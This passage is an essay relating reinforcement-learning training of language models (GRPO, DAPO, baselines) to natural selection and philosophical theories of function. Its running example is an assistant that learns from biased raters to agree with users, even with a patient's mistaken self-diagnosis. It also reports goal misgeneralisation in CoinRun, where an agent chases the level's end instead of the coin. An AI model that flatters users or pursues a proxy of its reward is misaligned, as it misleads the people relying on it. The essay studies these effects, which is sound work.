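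Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the consequences with a game in which a player wins by matching the opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, training with the plain gradient had made tails rare in the player's policy, so the player was slow to switch to tails. The delay grew when they added a third option that always lost. An algorithm closely related to the replicator equation adapted much faster.

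The extra factor of p arises because an algorithm that learns from samples draws each response in proportion to its probability p. To match the replicator equation's rate, the algorithm would have to multiply the effect of each sampled response by 1/p, which is 100 for a response with probability 0.01. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction makes the updates more variable, because a single lucky or unlucky sample can then have a large effect.

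Both rates are zero when p is 0 or 1, since there is nothing to compare. Softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero, but a finite sample can easily miss a rare response. If the model agrees once in a thousand times, fewer than 2% of groups of sixteen responses will include one that agrees.

These formulas also treat the two scores as independent of everything else in the model. But in a language model, the same weights produce every response, so training on some responses changes the probability of others. Because a response is a long series of words, training can also build up combinations that the model almost never produced at first. In the mathematical training described in *DAPO* (2025), the model at first hardly ever checked or reconsidered its earlier steps, but it did so later in training.

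### Responses to the same prompt

Many developers now compare responses in groups. The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods typically trained a second model to predict the reward and used its prediction as the baseline. In GRPO, the model gives several responses to the same prompt, and the group supplies the baseline:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

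Suppose the model answers a problem eight times, and two answers earn a reward of 1 while six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. These figures use the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of responses when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by one less than that number would give advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

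If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, whether the answers are all right or all wrong. *OR Else* (2026) explains that, in practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Eight correct answers leave the policy unchanged, just as a good harvest leads to no selection in a field with only one genotype.

GRPO resembles a common garden experiment, in which biologists compare genotypes by growing them in the same environment. Every response in a group answers the same prompt, and usually the same scoring rule applies to all of them, so a response gets no credit for having an easy prompt.

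Groups with equal rewards become more common as a model improves, and they take up space in each batch without contributing to the policy gradient. DAPO, a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoids this with "dynamic sampling". It draws 16 answers to each mathematical problem, discards problems whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

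The researchers added their techniques one after another and tested the model on the 2024 problems of the American competition AIME. Plain GRPO scored 30. Four other techniques raised the score to 42, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50. Dynamic sampling added those last 8 points to a system that already had the other techniques, and it might add less in other settings. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling hindered further improvement after about 75 steps. However, the filter it describes can discard the correct answers to a problem and keep the wrong ones, unlike DAPO's.

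Discarding a group with zero advantages removes nothing from the update, but replacing it changes the update by adding responses to other problems. If a model solves a problem half the time, 16 attempts almost always include both successes and failures. If it solves the problem 1% or 99% of the time, only about 15% of groups pass the filter. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that DAPO concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. The environment in which responses compete therefore depends on the filter and on what the model can already do, as well as on the problems the developers collected.

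Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each problem counts. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer if four are correct. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) deliberately further amplifies the advantage of rare correct answers to hard problems.

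Training can also reduce the variation it depends on. In the first DAPO experiments, the answers in some groups soon became nearly identical, partly because one update could raise a word's probability by at most 20% of its current value. A word with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012, while the limit hardly constrained a word already at 0.9. Raising the limit to 28% kept the answers more diverse. Frank describes a similar loss in biology, where strong selection reduces the variation in a trait, which slows further change until mutation or another process restores the variation.

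### Baselines, drift and habitat choice

Training could also use a single baseline for all prompts, such as the average reward over a whole batch. This seems to risk the same error as with the plants on leaded soil. If an assistant happened to agree mostly on easy prompts, its rewards might seem to come from agreeing.

Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged. With two responses, a sampled agreement moves z in proportion to 1 − p and a sampled disagreement moves it in proportion to −p. Subtracting the same baseline b from both rewards therefore changes the expected update by −b[p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p], which is zero. Similarly, Salimans and colleagues use the fact that, in evolution strategies, subtracting the unperturbed model's reward from every copy's reward does not change the expected update.

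A pooled baseline can still mislead the algorithm in a particular batch. Suppose there is an easy prompt on which every response earns 0.9 and a hard one on which every response earns 0.1. The model agrees half the time on each, and agreeing makes no difference to the reward. The algorithm draws one response per prompt and uses the overall average of 0.5 as the baseline. There are four equally likely results:

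| Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Push towards agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 0 |
| Agrees | Disagrees | +0.4 |
| Disagrees | Agrees | −0.4 |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 0 |

The pushes average zero, but in half of the batches chance alone changes the model's tendency to agree. With separate baselines of 0.9 and 0.1, every push would be zero. Chance correlations between responses and difficulty play the role of drift here, and comparing responses to the same prompt removes this source of drift.

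The expected push would be zero even if the model regularly agreed more on easy prompts. The covariance between agreeing and reward, pooled across prompts, would then be positive, as it was for the plants, but the expected gradient contains only the covariances within each prompt.

GRPO's baseline depends slightly on the response being scored, because that response's own reward is included in the group mean. With eight responses per group, subtracting the mean makes the expected step one eighth smaller but does not change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes the relative importance of prompts.

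The situation is different when a model's own action leads it to easier conditions. For example, a coding agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, might start by either writing tests or editing the program immediately. It might succeed 80% of the time when it writes tests first and 40% of the time when it edits immediately. If it chooses each option half the time, its average success rate is 60%, so writing tests has an advantage of +0.2 and editing immediately has an advantage of −0.2.

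Writing tests first is the counterpart of habitat choice, in which an insect gains by laying its eggs on the better plant. If the algorithm compared only attempts that had already reached the same later state, it would never compare attempts with tests to attempts without them, so the benefit of writing tests would not affect the comparison. The baseline for a choice must therefore be calculated from the state in which the model makes it. GRPO meets this condition for the first step if all attempts in a group start from the same task and each attempt's final reward counts for all its steps.

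The same distinction applies to lenient and strict raters. If chance sends more of the agreeing responses to lenient raters, their higher rewards are noise. But if the company's software always sends them to lenient raters, agreeing causes higher rewards, and training will favour it even though no rater cares about agreement.

### A behaviour that helps in one task and harms in another

Comparing responses to the same prompt makes each comparison fair, but the algorithm still adds up the results from different prompts. Suppose a company trains one assistant for coding and tutoring. A disposition to give the finished solution immediately raises the average reward in coding by 0.3 and lowers it in tutoring by 0.1. If a fraction s of the training prompts are coding prompts, the net effect is

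0.3s − 0.1(1 − s)

With equal shares of coding and tutoring prompts, the disposition to give solutions immediately gains 0.10 on average. With 10% coding and 90% tutoring, it loses 0.06. The gains from coding and the losses from tutoring balance when a quarter of the prompts are about coding. Whether training selected for the disposition would therefore depend on the mixture, much as the success of copper-tolerant grass depended on how many seeds landed on contaminated soil.

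This calculation assumes that the model must either have the disposition in both tasks or lack it in both. A policy sets probabilities for each input separately, however, and a request to fix a program looks quite different from a pupil's question. A model that can use this difference may give solutions only in coding:

| Policy | Equal shares | 10% coding, 90% tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the solution immediately | +0.10 | −0.06 |
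| Never does | 0 | 0 |
| Does so only in coding | +0.15 | +0.03 |

The conditional policy is best with either mixture. If the model's probabilities in the two tasks can change independently, training on coding prompts makes the behaviour more likely in coding, and training on tutoring prompts makes it less likely in tutoring. Each task's share of the prompts affects how fast its probability changes, but not the direction. The net loss of 0.06 does not imply that the behaviour will disappear from coding.

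How far a real model keeps its tasks separate is an empirical question. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first analyse an idealised model that mixes several fixed policies. Each policy may behave differently in different tasks, but training can change only how often the model uses each policy overall. They prove that plain gradient training concentrates on the policies with the highest average reward in training. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at first keeps increasing relative to the other, whereas the replicator equation would leave their ratio unchanged.

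They then built a small language model that approximated such a mixture by training it to imitate two characters who answer the same multiple-choice questions. Alice answers correctly when the question is labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses when it is labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model spoke as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers.

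The model came to speak almost always as Alice. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The researchers measured accuracy by always taking the model's most probable words. In preliminary runs with random sampling, accuracy on A questions doubled from 30% to 60%, as one would expect if Alice replaced Bob.

The labels made the tasks easy to tell apart, and Alice's behaviour depended on them. The change to Alice still spread from A questions to B questions, although the model could in principle have remained half Bob on B questions. Training included no B questions, so no rewards counteracted this spread. Training on both kinds could have rewarded Bob on B questions, but the model might not have learned to switch characters. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment is artificial, because they built the link between the two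 behaviours into the model beforehand. It still shows that training on one task can change behaviour on another, even when the input clearly identifies the task.

### Frank's common equation

Frank, an evolutionary biologist, derives natural selection and the main learning algorithms from the Price equation. He begins with a population of parameter lists, each with a frequency. With relative fitness w scaled so that its average is 1, the equation's selection term for a parameter θ is simply Cov(w, θ). He then fits a straight line to the relation between fitness and the parameter. If the line has slope f, the covariance equals f times the variance of θ. For many parameters, the variance becomes a matrix M of variances and covariances, and f becomes a list of slopes. Writing b for the remaining systematic changes and ξ for random noise, Frank gets what he calls the force-metric-bias law:

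Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

In the last step of the derivation, the population shrinks towards a single point, and the slope of the fitted line becomes the gradient at that point. The variance shrinks to zero, so something else has to determine the size of the step. In plain gradient descent, M is the learning rate, applied equally in every direction.

In the one-weight example, the copies with weights 1.9 and 2.1 earned rewards of 0.5 and 0.6. Dividing by their average reward gives relative fitnesses of about 0.909 and 1.091, so the slope of relative fitness against weight is about 0.91. The variance of the weights is 0.01. If the copies reproduced in proportion to their rewards, the average weight would rise by 0.91 × 0.01, from 2.0 to about 2.009. Gradient descent on a single model with the same slope and a learning rate of 0.01 would give the same result. The learning rate, which the developer chose,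 replaces the variance, which measures how much the copies differ.

The term b covers changes that do not come from current differences in performance. Many training algorithms use momentum, which adds part of earlier updates to the current one. Some also use weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero whether or not this improves the score. A change in behaviour during training may therefore result partly from these processes as well as from reward.

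Frank places the algorithms on a spectrum from those that use a single point to those that use a population. Evolution strategies are near the population end, and plain gradient descent is at the single-point end. He calls gradient descent on random batches a "quasi-population" method, because it averages the slopes from many examples and noise makes the weights wander through a range of values over time. But the examples in a batch all test the same weights, and the values that the weights pass through at different times do not compete as plants in a field do.

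Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. Given M, f and the other terms, the update is the same size whether they came from a real population or from a calculation. The mathematical unity therefore cannot show that a given training run contained competing variants. Whether it did still affects what the process can do. A biological population cannot respond directly to selection in a direction in which its members do not vary, however great the benefit, whereas gradient descent can move the weights in that direction at once, without needing any variants that differ along it.

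## Is gradient-based training a selection process, or only like one?

Frank's equation gives the size of a change but not the kind of process that caused it. Psychologists faced a similar question about animals that learn from rewards. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), B. F. Skinner argued that consequences shape an individual's behaviour during its lifetime much as natural selection shapes a species. A rat that gets food when it presses a lever presses it more often and performs unrewarded actions less often.

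Twenty years later, David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn proposed an account of selection to cover evolution, the immune system and learning. It requires repeated cycles of variation, replication and interaction with an environment that causes some variants to replicate more than others. The immune system fits this well, because it produces a vast range of antibodies and multiplies the ones that match an invading substance. Learning fits less easily, because it isn't obvious that a rat's second press of the lever is a copy of its first.

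Millikan thinks that a behaviour repeated because it was rewarded is a copy of the earlier behaviour. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, doubts this and describes trial and error as the retention of one disposition at the expense of others. The same doubt applies to training, because when raters reward an agreeing response, the algorithm changes the weights and discards the response. If selection requires copying and changing the weights isn't copying, training only resembles selection.

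### Retention without copying

Garson argues that copying is unnecessary. On his theory, a function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. Differential retention means some variants last longer than others because of what they do.

His main examples are synapses, the connections that neurons make with each other and with muscles. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and two weeks later only one of them still does. Synapses have no offspring, but here they compete for a single place. Similarly, if a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye over the next few months. The active connections must be driving out the inactive ones, rather than the inactive ones being lost through disuse alone, because a kitten with both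 eyes covered keeps its neurons' connections to both.

Garson contrasts these cases with Hebb's rule, under which a connection grows stronger when one neuron often activates another. He holds that if no other connection loses out as a result, nothing has been selected and no new function arises.

Philosophers accept that natural selection creates functions because it explains why a trait exists, separates functions from lucky accidents, and allows for malfunction. Garson defends the theory by arguing that retention does the same. The kitten's cortex has connections to the open eye because those connections carried visual information, and they would be malfunctioning if they stopped carrying it. He concludes that the copying requirement is arbitrary.

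### Rocks on a beach

If helping something last longer is enough to give a trait a function, many things seem to have functions. Justine Kingsbury gave the example of rocks on a beach. Waves wear away soft rocks and leave hard ones, yet no biologist would say that hardness has the function of resisting waves, or that a rock malfunctions when it crumbles.

Garson replied that selection happens in a population, whose members affect each other's chances. A scattered rock erodes at the same rate whatever happens to the others. Neander then suggested piling the rocks up, so that the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson answered that in a real population most members affect most others, whereas a rock in a pile touches only its neighbours. In a pyramid of ten rocks, for example, only 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch.

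Roloff (2023) points out in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* that this answer depends on the size of the pile. In a pile of three rocks that all touch, the ratio is 1. Brandon Conley imagined a machine that shakes rocks in a container until each has collided with all the others, and Peter Schulte imagined a rockfall.

As a remedy, Schulte also required that the members of a population compete, in the sense that one member harms another by the same act that benefits itself. When two hungry mice run for one food pellet, the faster mouse harms the slower one by taking the food. Rocks don't compete in this sense, because a hard rock gains nothing by grinding a soft one and even wears itself down a little.

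In 2024 Garson accepted the idea but found the wording too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking harms the others that drink there while helping itself, but it isn't competing with them. Animals can also belong to one population by cooperating, he added, for instance by scaring rivals away from the water. On his revised definition, the members of a population are individuals of the same type that use common resources and, by doing so, affect each other's ability to use them, which in turn affects their chances of persisting, surviving or reproducing. The rocks share no resource, so they do not form a population.

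The biologist Richard Lewontin described two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. He regarded this as natural selection, and Pierrick Bourrat cites the case against Garson's definition, which implies that the faster strain's useful traits lack functions because the strains don't interact. Garson replies that interactions unite a population regardless of what anyone thinks, while a population defined by region depends on where an investigator draws the line. That is a good reason to define populations by interactions rather than regions, but it doesn't explain why the faster strain's traits should lack functions.

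Requiring copies wouldn't remove the unwanted functions either. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals can undergo a form of natural selection, and Kenneth Schaffner invented a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. Both cases involve differential copying, but it doesn't seem to give the crystals or the bearings functions.

### What do responses compete for?

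One of Garson's examples, which Roloff retells, resembles training with rewards. An octopus sees a crab, and this activates a neuron with two equally strong connections, one leading to attack and the other to retreat. The octopus attacks, the crab hurts it, and the pain weakens the connection to attack. Next time the octopus will probably retreat. An assistant changes in much the same way if it is equally likely to agree or disagree and gets a low reward for disagreeing.

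We can test Garson's 2024 definition on AI systems, though he does not do so himself. Suppose that when a user attributes chest pain to indigestion, a model agrees with probability 0.2 and disagrees with probability 0.8. If training raises the probability of agreeing to 0.3, the probability of disagreeing must fall to 0.7. The two responses appear to compete for a fixed total of probability.

However, it is doubtful that probability is a resource. Animals use water to stay alive, but the probability of a response is how often the model gives it, which measures the response's success and doesn't help to produce it. And if a share of a total counted as a resource, the scattered rocks would compete after all, because their shares always add up to 100%. When the soft rocks wear away, the hard ones might go from 50% to 80% of the rocks on the beach.

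The opportunity to respond is a better candidate. The model gives one response to each message, so agreeing uses up an opportunity to disagree. This is more like the rat's muscle fibre, which ends up with room for only one neuron, than like the rocks, where a hard rock that survives doesn't take a place that a soft rock needed. Getting the opportunity also helps a response to spread, because training can reward only the responses that the model gives, which is why a rare response gains so slowly under the plain gradient.

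Training on groups of responses adds another kind of competition, because the algorithm scores each response relative to the others in its group. Each additional correct response therefore lowers the scores of the other correct ones.

Garson argues that the infant's piercing cry has a function. Anyone who agrees has a further reason to count opportunities as a resource, since the piercing and softer cries compete only for the occasions on which the infant cries.

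The limits of the population are harder to identify. A particular message may appear only a few times in training, so the competitors that matter must be broader dispositions, such as agreeing with users' opinions or correcting them. These compete whenever a message contains an opinion. But the same weights also produce answers to other messages, and training on those can also strengthen or weaken the disposition to agree.

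Roloff raises this kind of problem for the octopus. An octopus's neurons die if it dies, so their survival also depends on how well it does against other octopuses, and Garson's 2023 conditions gave no reason to exclude those other octopuses. The 2024 definition helps somewhat because it treats dispositions as direct rivals only if they could have used the same opportunity, but it is still vague which messages offer the same kind of opportunity.

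Supervised learning is a weaker candidate for a selection process. Training makes the target output more likely because it appears in the training text, whether or not the model has ever produced it, so the effects of producing it cannot explain why the model became more disposed to do so. Garson notes that an animal can learn by imitating another without anything like selection, and supervised learning falls into the same category as imitation.

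### Copies and derived functions

Conley and Roloff think Garson was wrong to drop the copying requirement. They argue that Millikan's theory already provides functions for learned behaviour, so nothing is lost by keeping the requirement.

Copying, in Millikan's sense, requires that features of the copy depend on features of the original. If the marks on a page had been different, the marks on a photocopy of it would have been different. A child's left arm is not a copy of a parent's left arm, because a child whose parents had both lost theirs would still have one. By this test, a model's later responses may be loose copies of rewarded ones, because if raters had rewarded disagreement, later responses would have disagreed more often. The dependence is only statistical, since each update draws on many responses and changes the probabilities slightly. If statistical dependence is enough for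 copying, training with rewards involves selection even on the stricter theory.

If it isn't enough, trained dispositions can still have derived functions. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains these with Millikan's chameleon. The cells that colour its skin have the relational function of producing a colour that matches whatever the chameleon is sitting on. On a green-brown background, they are supposed to produce a green-brown pattern. That pattern has the derived function of hiding the chameleon from predators, because the cells produce it to hide the chameleon. Chameleons may never have had this exact pattern before, and no process selected it from among other patterns.

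Roloff treats learning in the same way. The octopus's brain has an evolved mechanism for strengthening connections that led to success. When this mechanism strengthens a connection, the connection gets its function from the mechanism, and no population of neurons is needed.

But a derived function has to come from something that already has a function, as Roloff says. The octopus's learning mechanism evolved by natural selection, whereas people designed the algorithms that train language models.

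This need not be an obstacle, since Roloff allows that tools have relational functions too. A camera is supposed to produce a picture that matches whatever is in front of it. Similarly, a training algorithm might be supposed to produce a model that scores well on whatever reward the developers supply. The algorithm may have this function directly, because developers copy GRPO from one project to the next when it has raised scores. The reward then corresponds to the chameleon's background, and the trained disposition derives its function from the algorithm.

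Garson's theory and the derived-function account can imply different functions for the assistant's tendency to agree. In Garson's theory, the function of agreeing is the effect that strengthened it, which was winning the raters' approval. In the derived-function account, the function depends on what the training procedure is for. If the procedure is for raising the score, agreeing performs its function. If it is for producing an assistant that gives sound answers, the tendency fails to perform its function when the assistant agrees with a pupil's faulty algebra.

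Roloff discusses a similar disagreement that Garson and David Papineau had with Millikan's theory over addictive drugs. Normally, dopamine strengthens behaviour that led to something good for the animal. Drugs such as nicotine release dopamine directly and so strengthen the behaviour of taking them. Garson and Papineau hold that this behaviour acquires the function of obtaining the drug, but that it can have no function on Millikan's theory. Roloff replies that the behaviour still has derived functions on that theory, because dopamine strengthened the connections in nearly the usual way. The mechanism is intact and only its circumstances are abnormal. In the assistant's case, the algorithm likewise works as designed, but the raters' bias makes the reward a poor guide to sound answers.

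Garson also says his theory concerns biological functions, so failing to cover artefacts would not count against it. A trained model is an unusual artefact because its developers did not design its dispositions one by one. Garson allows that selection can involve people's minds without the resulting functions depending on what anyone now wants. If sampled responses really are in competition, the developers' wish for an honest assistant doesn't change which effect made agreement more common.

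### Two procedures with the same result

Evolution strategies provide a test for these views. Suppose two developers each move the earlier model's single weight from 2.0 to 2.05. The first uses an evolution strategy, which compares the rewards of perturbed copies. The second calculates the slope from a formula for the reward. If selection requires actual variants, only the first developer's model has a weight with a history of selection, although the two models are now identical and will behave the same way everywhere.

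Defenders of historical theories can accept this, because they already hold that a person and an accidental physical duplicate of that person differ in function.

But Garson's own argument makes the result harder to accept. He dropped the requirement for copying because retention explains a trait's presence by its effects as well as copying does. In the second developer's case, an effect on reward also explains the new weight, since a slope of zero would have left the weight unchanged. By the same reasoning, one could drop the requirement for actual variants.

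Garson could reply that the slope describes only what a slightly higher weight would do, whereas selected effects are things that past instances actually did. An engineer who builds a longer wing after calculating that it will give more lift has designed the wing without selecting it from a population of wings. If the theory did not require a population, it would not exclude the rocks.

The online forum post *Optimisation* classes gradient descent as a selective process, and its readers argued about the same point. One objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and no competition. Another replied that it could be seen as selecting among all the possible small steps, with the local slope determining which one is taken. But only one of those steps ever happens. A ball rolling downhill also selects, in that sense, among the directions it could have rolled, and this doesn't give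 its path a function.

Evolution strategies are a less clear case of selection than they appear. In the simplest version, each copy changes the weights by an amount that depends only on its own reward, so one copy's success doesn't reduce another's influence. The copies are then like Lewontin's bacteria, and it is hard to find a resource that would make them a population under Garson's 2024 definition. If the algorithm instead ranks the copies by reward, one can rise only if another falls, so they do seem to compete. It would be strange if this small change determined whether the process was selection, which suggests that competition for a resource matters less than having actual variants whose different effects determine what happens next.

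By that standard, policy-gradient training involves both selection and calculation. The model gives different responses, which earn different rewards, and these differences determine which responses become more common. The algorithm then calculates the change in the weights without trying out alternative weights. It is therefore reasonable to say that the training selects among responses, or among the dispositions they express, but it selects weights only figuratively. Supervised learning selects responses only figuratively too, apart from any selection people made when choosing the examples.

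### One model that changes

Training changes a single model, whereas natural selection changes the make-up of a population. This difference matters because philosophers disagree about whether selection can explain why a particular zebra has stripes, or only how common stripes are among zebras.

Sober argues that selection cannot explain why an individual has the traits it has. In *The Nature of Selection*, he imagined a room open only to children who can read at a certain level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but each child can do so because of what that child learned. Similarly, an individual zebra has stripes because of the genes it inherited and how it developed.

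Neander replied that selection also affects which traits arise in the first place. A complex trait usually builds on simpler ones, and selection makes it more likely to appear by increasing the number of animals that have the simpler ones. Garson agrees that this happens, but thinks it explains only why the trait occurs in the population at all. He adds that the question hardly affects his theory, since when biologists say what stripes are for, they want to know why zebras in general have them.

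Training a model looks more like teaching a child than like choosing which children to admit to a room. If a company trains five assistants and releases only the one that testers like best, its choice may explain why the released assistant is agreeable, but not how that assistant became agreeable. One might conclude from Sober's view that selection cannot explain a disposition that a single model acquired.

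That conclusion is mistaken because the individuals that vary within training are responses. The disposition to agree belongs to a single model, but it is also the frequency of agreement in a population of responses. If the model agrees with 90% of mistaken opinions, selection among responses can explain the 90% even on Sober's view. It cannot explain why a particular response agreed, which depends on the message, the current weights and a random draw.

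Neander's point that selection can help create the variants it later favours applies to training as well. Suppose a successful answer requires two unusual steps, each of which the model takes once in a hundred attempts. Both steps then occur together once in 10,000 attempts, which may be too rare for training ever to reward the combination. If the first step is useful by itself and training raises its probability to one half, the combination occurs once in 200 attempts.

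Roloff argues against Garson that retention explains only why an individual still exists, not why a trait spread through a population. Without reproduction, a trait can become more common only if things without it disappear, as the soft rocks do. On his view, functions that arise by retention are therefore borderline cases at best.

The objection is weaker for training than for synapses or rocks, because a rewarded response can become more common as well as outlast its rivals. It can go from one in a hundred responses to nine in ten. Roloff considers a similar case, in which some crystals grow faster than others, and leaves open whether a trait becomes more common when its bearers only get bigger. The answer is clearer for responses, because we can count how often the model gives them.

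### Selection history and what a model represents

Philosophers who write about language models mostly discuss selection to work out whether the models' internal states represent the world. According to teleosemantic theories, what an internal state represents depends on its function. For example, a toad has a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and that state helped its ancestors catch flies. On one such theory, this is why the state represents small, dark, moving things. If training gives a model's internal states functions, they might represent the world in the same way.

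Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training meets the requirement because it is a form of artificial selection. They say that weights that reduce the loss are more likely to persist, just as traits that increase fitness are. They see one crucial difference: mutations are random, while the training algorithm adjusts the weights toward lower loss. They consider this difference irrelevant because both processes establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

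Goldstein and Levinstein may be right that selection doesn't require random variation. A breeder who could order useful mutations would still be selecting if she then compared the animals. The greater difficulty is that gradient descent doesn't compare sets of weights. Each step overwrites the previous weights, so there are never two sets available at the same time, one of which outlasts the other. Their argument works better for responses that earn rewards, but they base it on the weights and the loss.

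*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, is more sceptical. It argues that current language models face serious and neglected difficulties in meeting the requirement of a selection history. According to the paper, after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, its internal states represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns the model into an assistant, then redirects those states towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in people's judgments of outputs. The paper adds that a model may not need to represent the world to understand things about it.

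In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the internal states of a model trained only on text can be about things such as dogs, uranium or elections. They argue that training can give these states functions that involve the world. As *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) summarises their argument, certain kinds of training require a model's outputs to match how things are, which could give the model such a function. They also suggest that a model may acquire functions from examples in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. That seems to be selection only if something compares alternatives as the model reads the prompt. Others loosen the historical requirement, including Nicholas Shea, whose account *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) finds useful for AI systems.

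Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that teleosemantics became credible through its application to animals that lacked language and whose internal states helped them to feed or flee. He argues that a language model's outputs are selected for being adequate as language, and that any link between the model's history and the world derives from the human raters.

The strength of this point depends on the scoring rule. Raters who like agreement will approve when the assistant agrees with a patient that his chest pain is indigestion, whether or not it is, so the reward depends on the patient's opinion rather than the cause of the pain. If the raters first look up the diagnosis, the reward does depend on the cause, but only through the raters. When an automatic check runs a program that the model has written, the reward depends on whether the program works, without relying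 on a rater's opinion.

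## Which effect was selected for when several always occurred together in training?

A reward that depends on a patient's opinion differs from one that depends on the actual cause of his pain only if the opinion is sometimes wrong. Suppose that every opinion in the assistant's training messages was true. Then the assistant both pleased the rater and confirmed a true belief whenever it agreed, and did neither when it disagreed. The two effects were coextensive in training, meaning that every response with one also had the other, so no difference in reward could favour one over the other.

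Suppose two companies train assistants on these messages, from the same starting weights and with the same random draws. Raters at one company reward only agreement, and raters at the other reward only truth. Every response still gets the same reward at both companies, so the two assistants end up with identical weights and will give the same answer when a pupil shows them faulty algebra. Even if training selected for different effects at the two companies, knowing this would not help us predict what either assistant will do.

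### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately made two effects coincide in a simple video game called CoinRun: getting a coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. The agent, a neural network that receives only the image on the screen, starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agent with a policy-gradient method on 100,000 randomly generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves.

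The researchers then tested the agent with the coin in random places that it could reach. It still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. If the agent had died or got stuck, that would have been a failure of capability instead.

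Counting coins can hide the problem, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained in this way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The study suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. It did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving right after passing it. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it by accident. Their own agents missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

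The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomising its position in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. At the 2023 study's rate, an agent that ignored the coin would miss it in about 41% of those levels, or about 0.8% of all training levels. A very small loss of reward was therefore enough to change what the agent pursued. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues found that an agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level when training spread the coin evenly over only the rightmost 20%.

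Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and in 950 test images the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The researchers then changed the game to let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's prediction was highest just before it. Every reward in training had come from getting the coin, but the critic had learned to predict reward at the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

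To define goal misgeneralisation precisely, one needs a way to tell whether behaviour is directed at a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some unknown reward R:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior probability of each possible reward, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take the path τ. The other explanation treats the system as a device with a fixed rule linking observations to actions, and it averages over possible rules in the same way. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns little reward in the new environment but its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

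The researchers checked the definition on paths they had constructed on a small grid. A path that led directly to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point. This method can suggest which goal fits a system's behaviour in a new setting, but that goal may differ from the effect that earned the reward in training.

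### Fodor's argument and the replies

Fodor made an argument against selection-for in 2008 and developed it with Piattelli-Palmarini in 2010. It concerns two traits that always occur together, but it applies equally to two effects that do. In their replies to critics in the paperback of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, they argue that natural selection, unlike a scientist, cannot run experiments or look inside an animal, so it can respond only to the correlation between a trait and fitness, which is the same for both traits.

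Ned Block and Philip Kitcher replied, according to the summary in Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, that causation itself distinguishes the selected trait from those that accompany it. If a dark colour helps moths to reproduce, no further mechanism has to pick that colour out. Godfrey-Smith, in *It Got Eaten*, makes a similar point with an imaginary population in which the animals with a conspicuous skin colour always have a particular internal colour too. A predator spots one of these animals because of its skin colour and eats it. The internal colour played no part in the death. If this can be true of one animal, it can be true of a thousand, and then the population changes because of skin colour alone.

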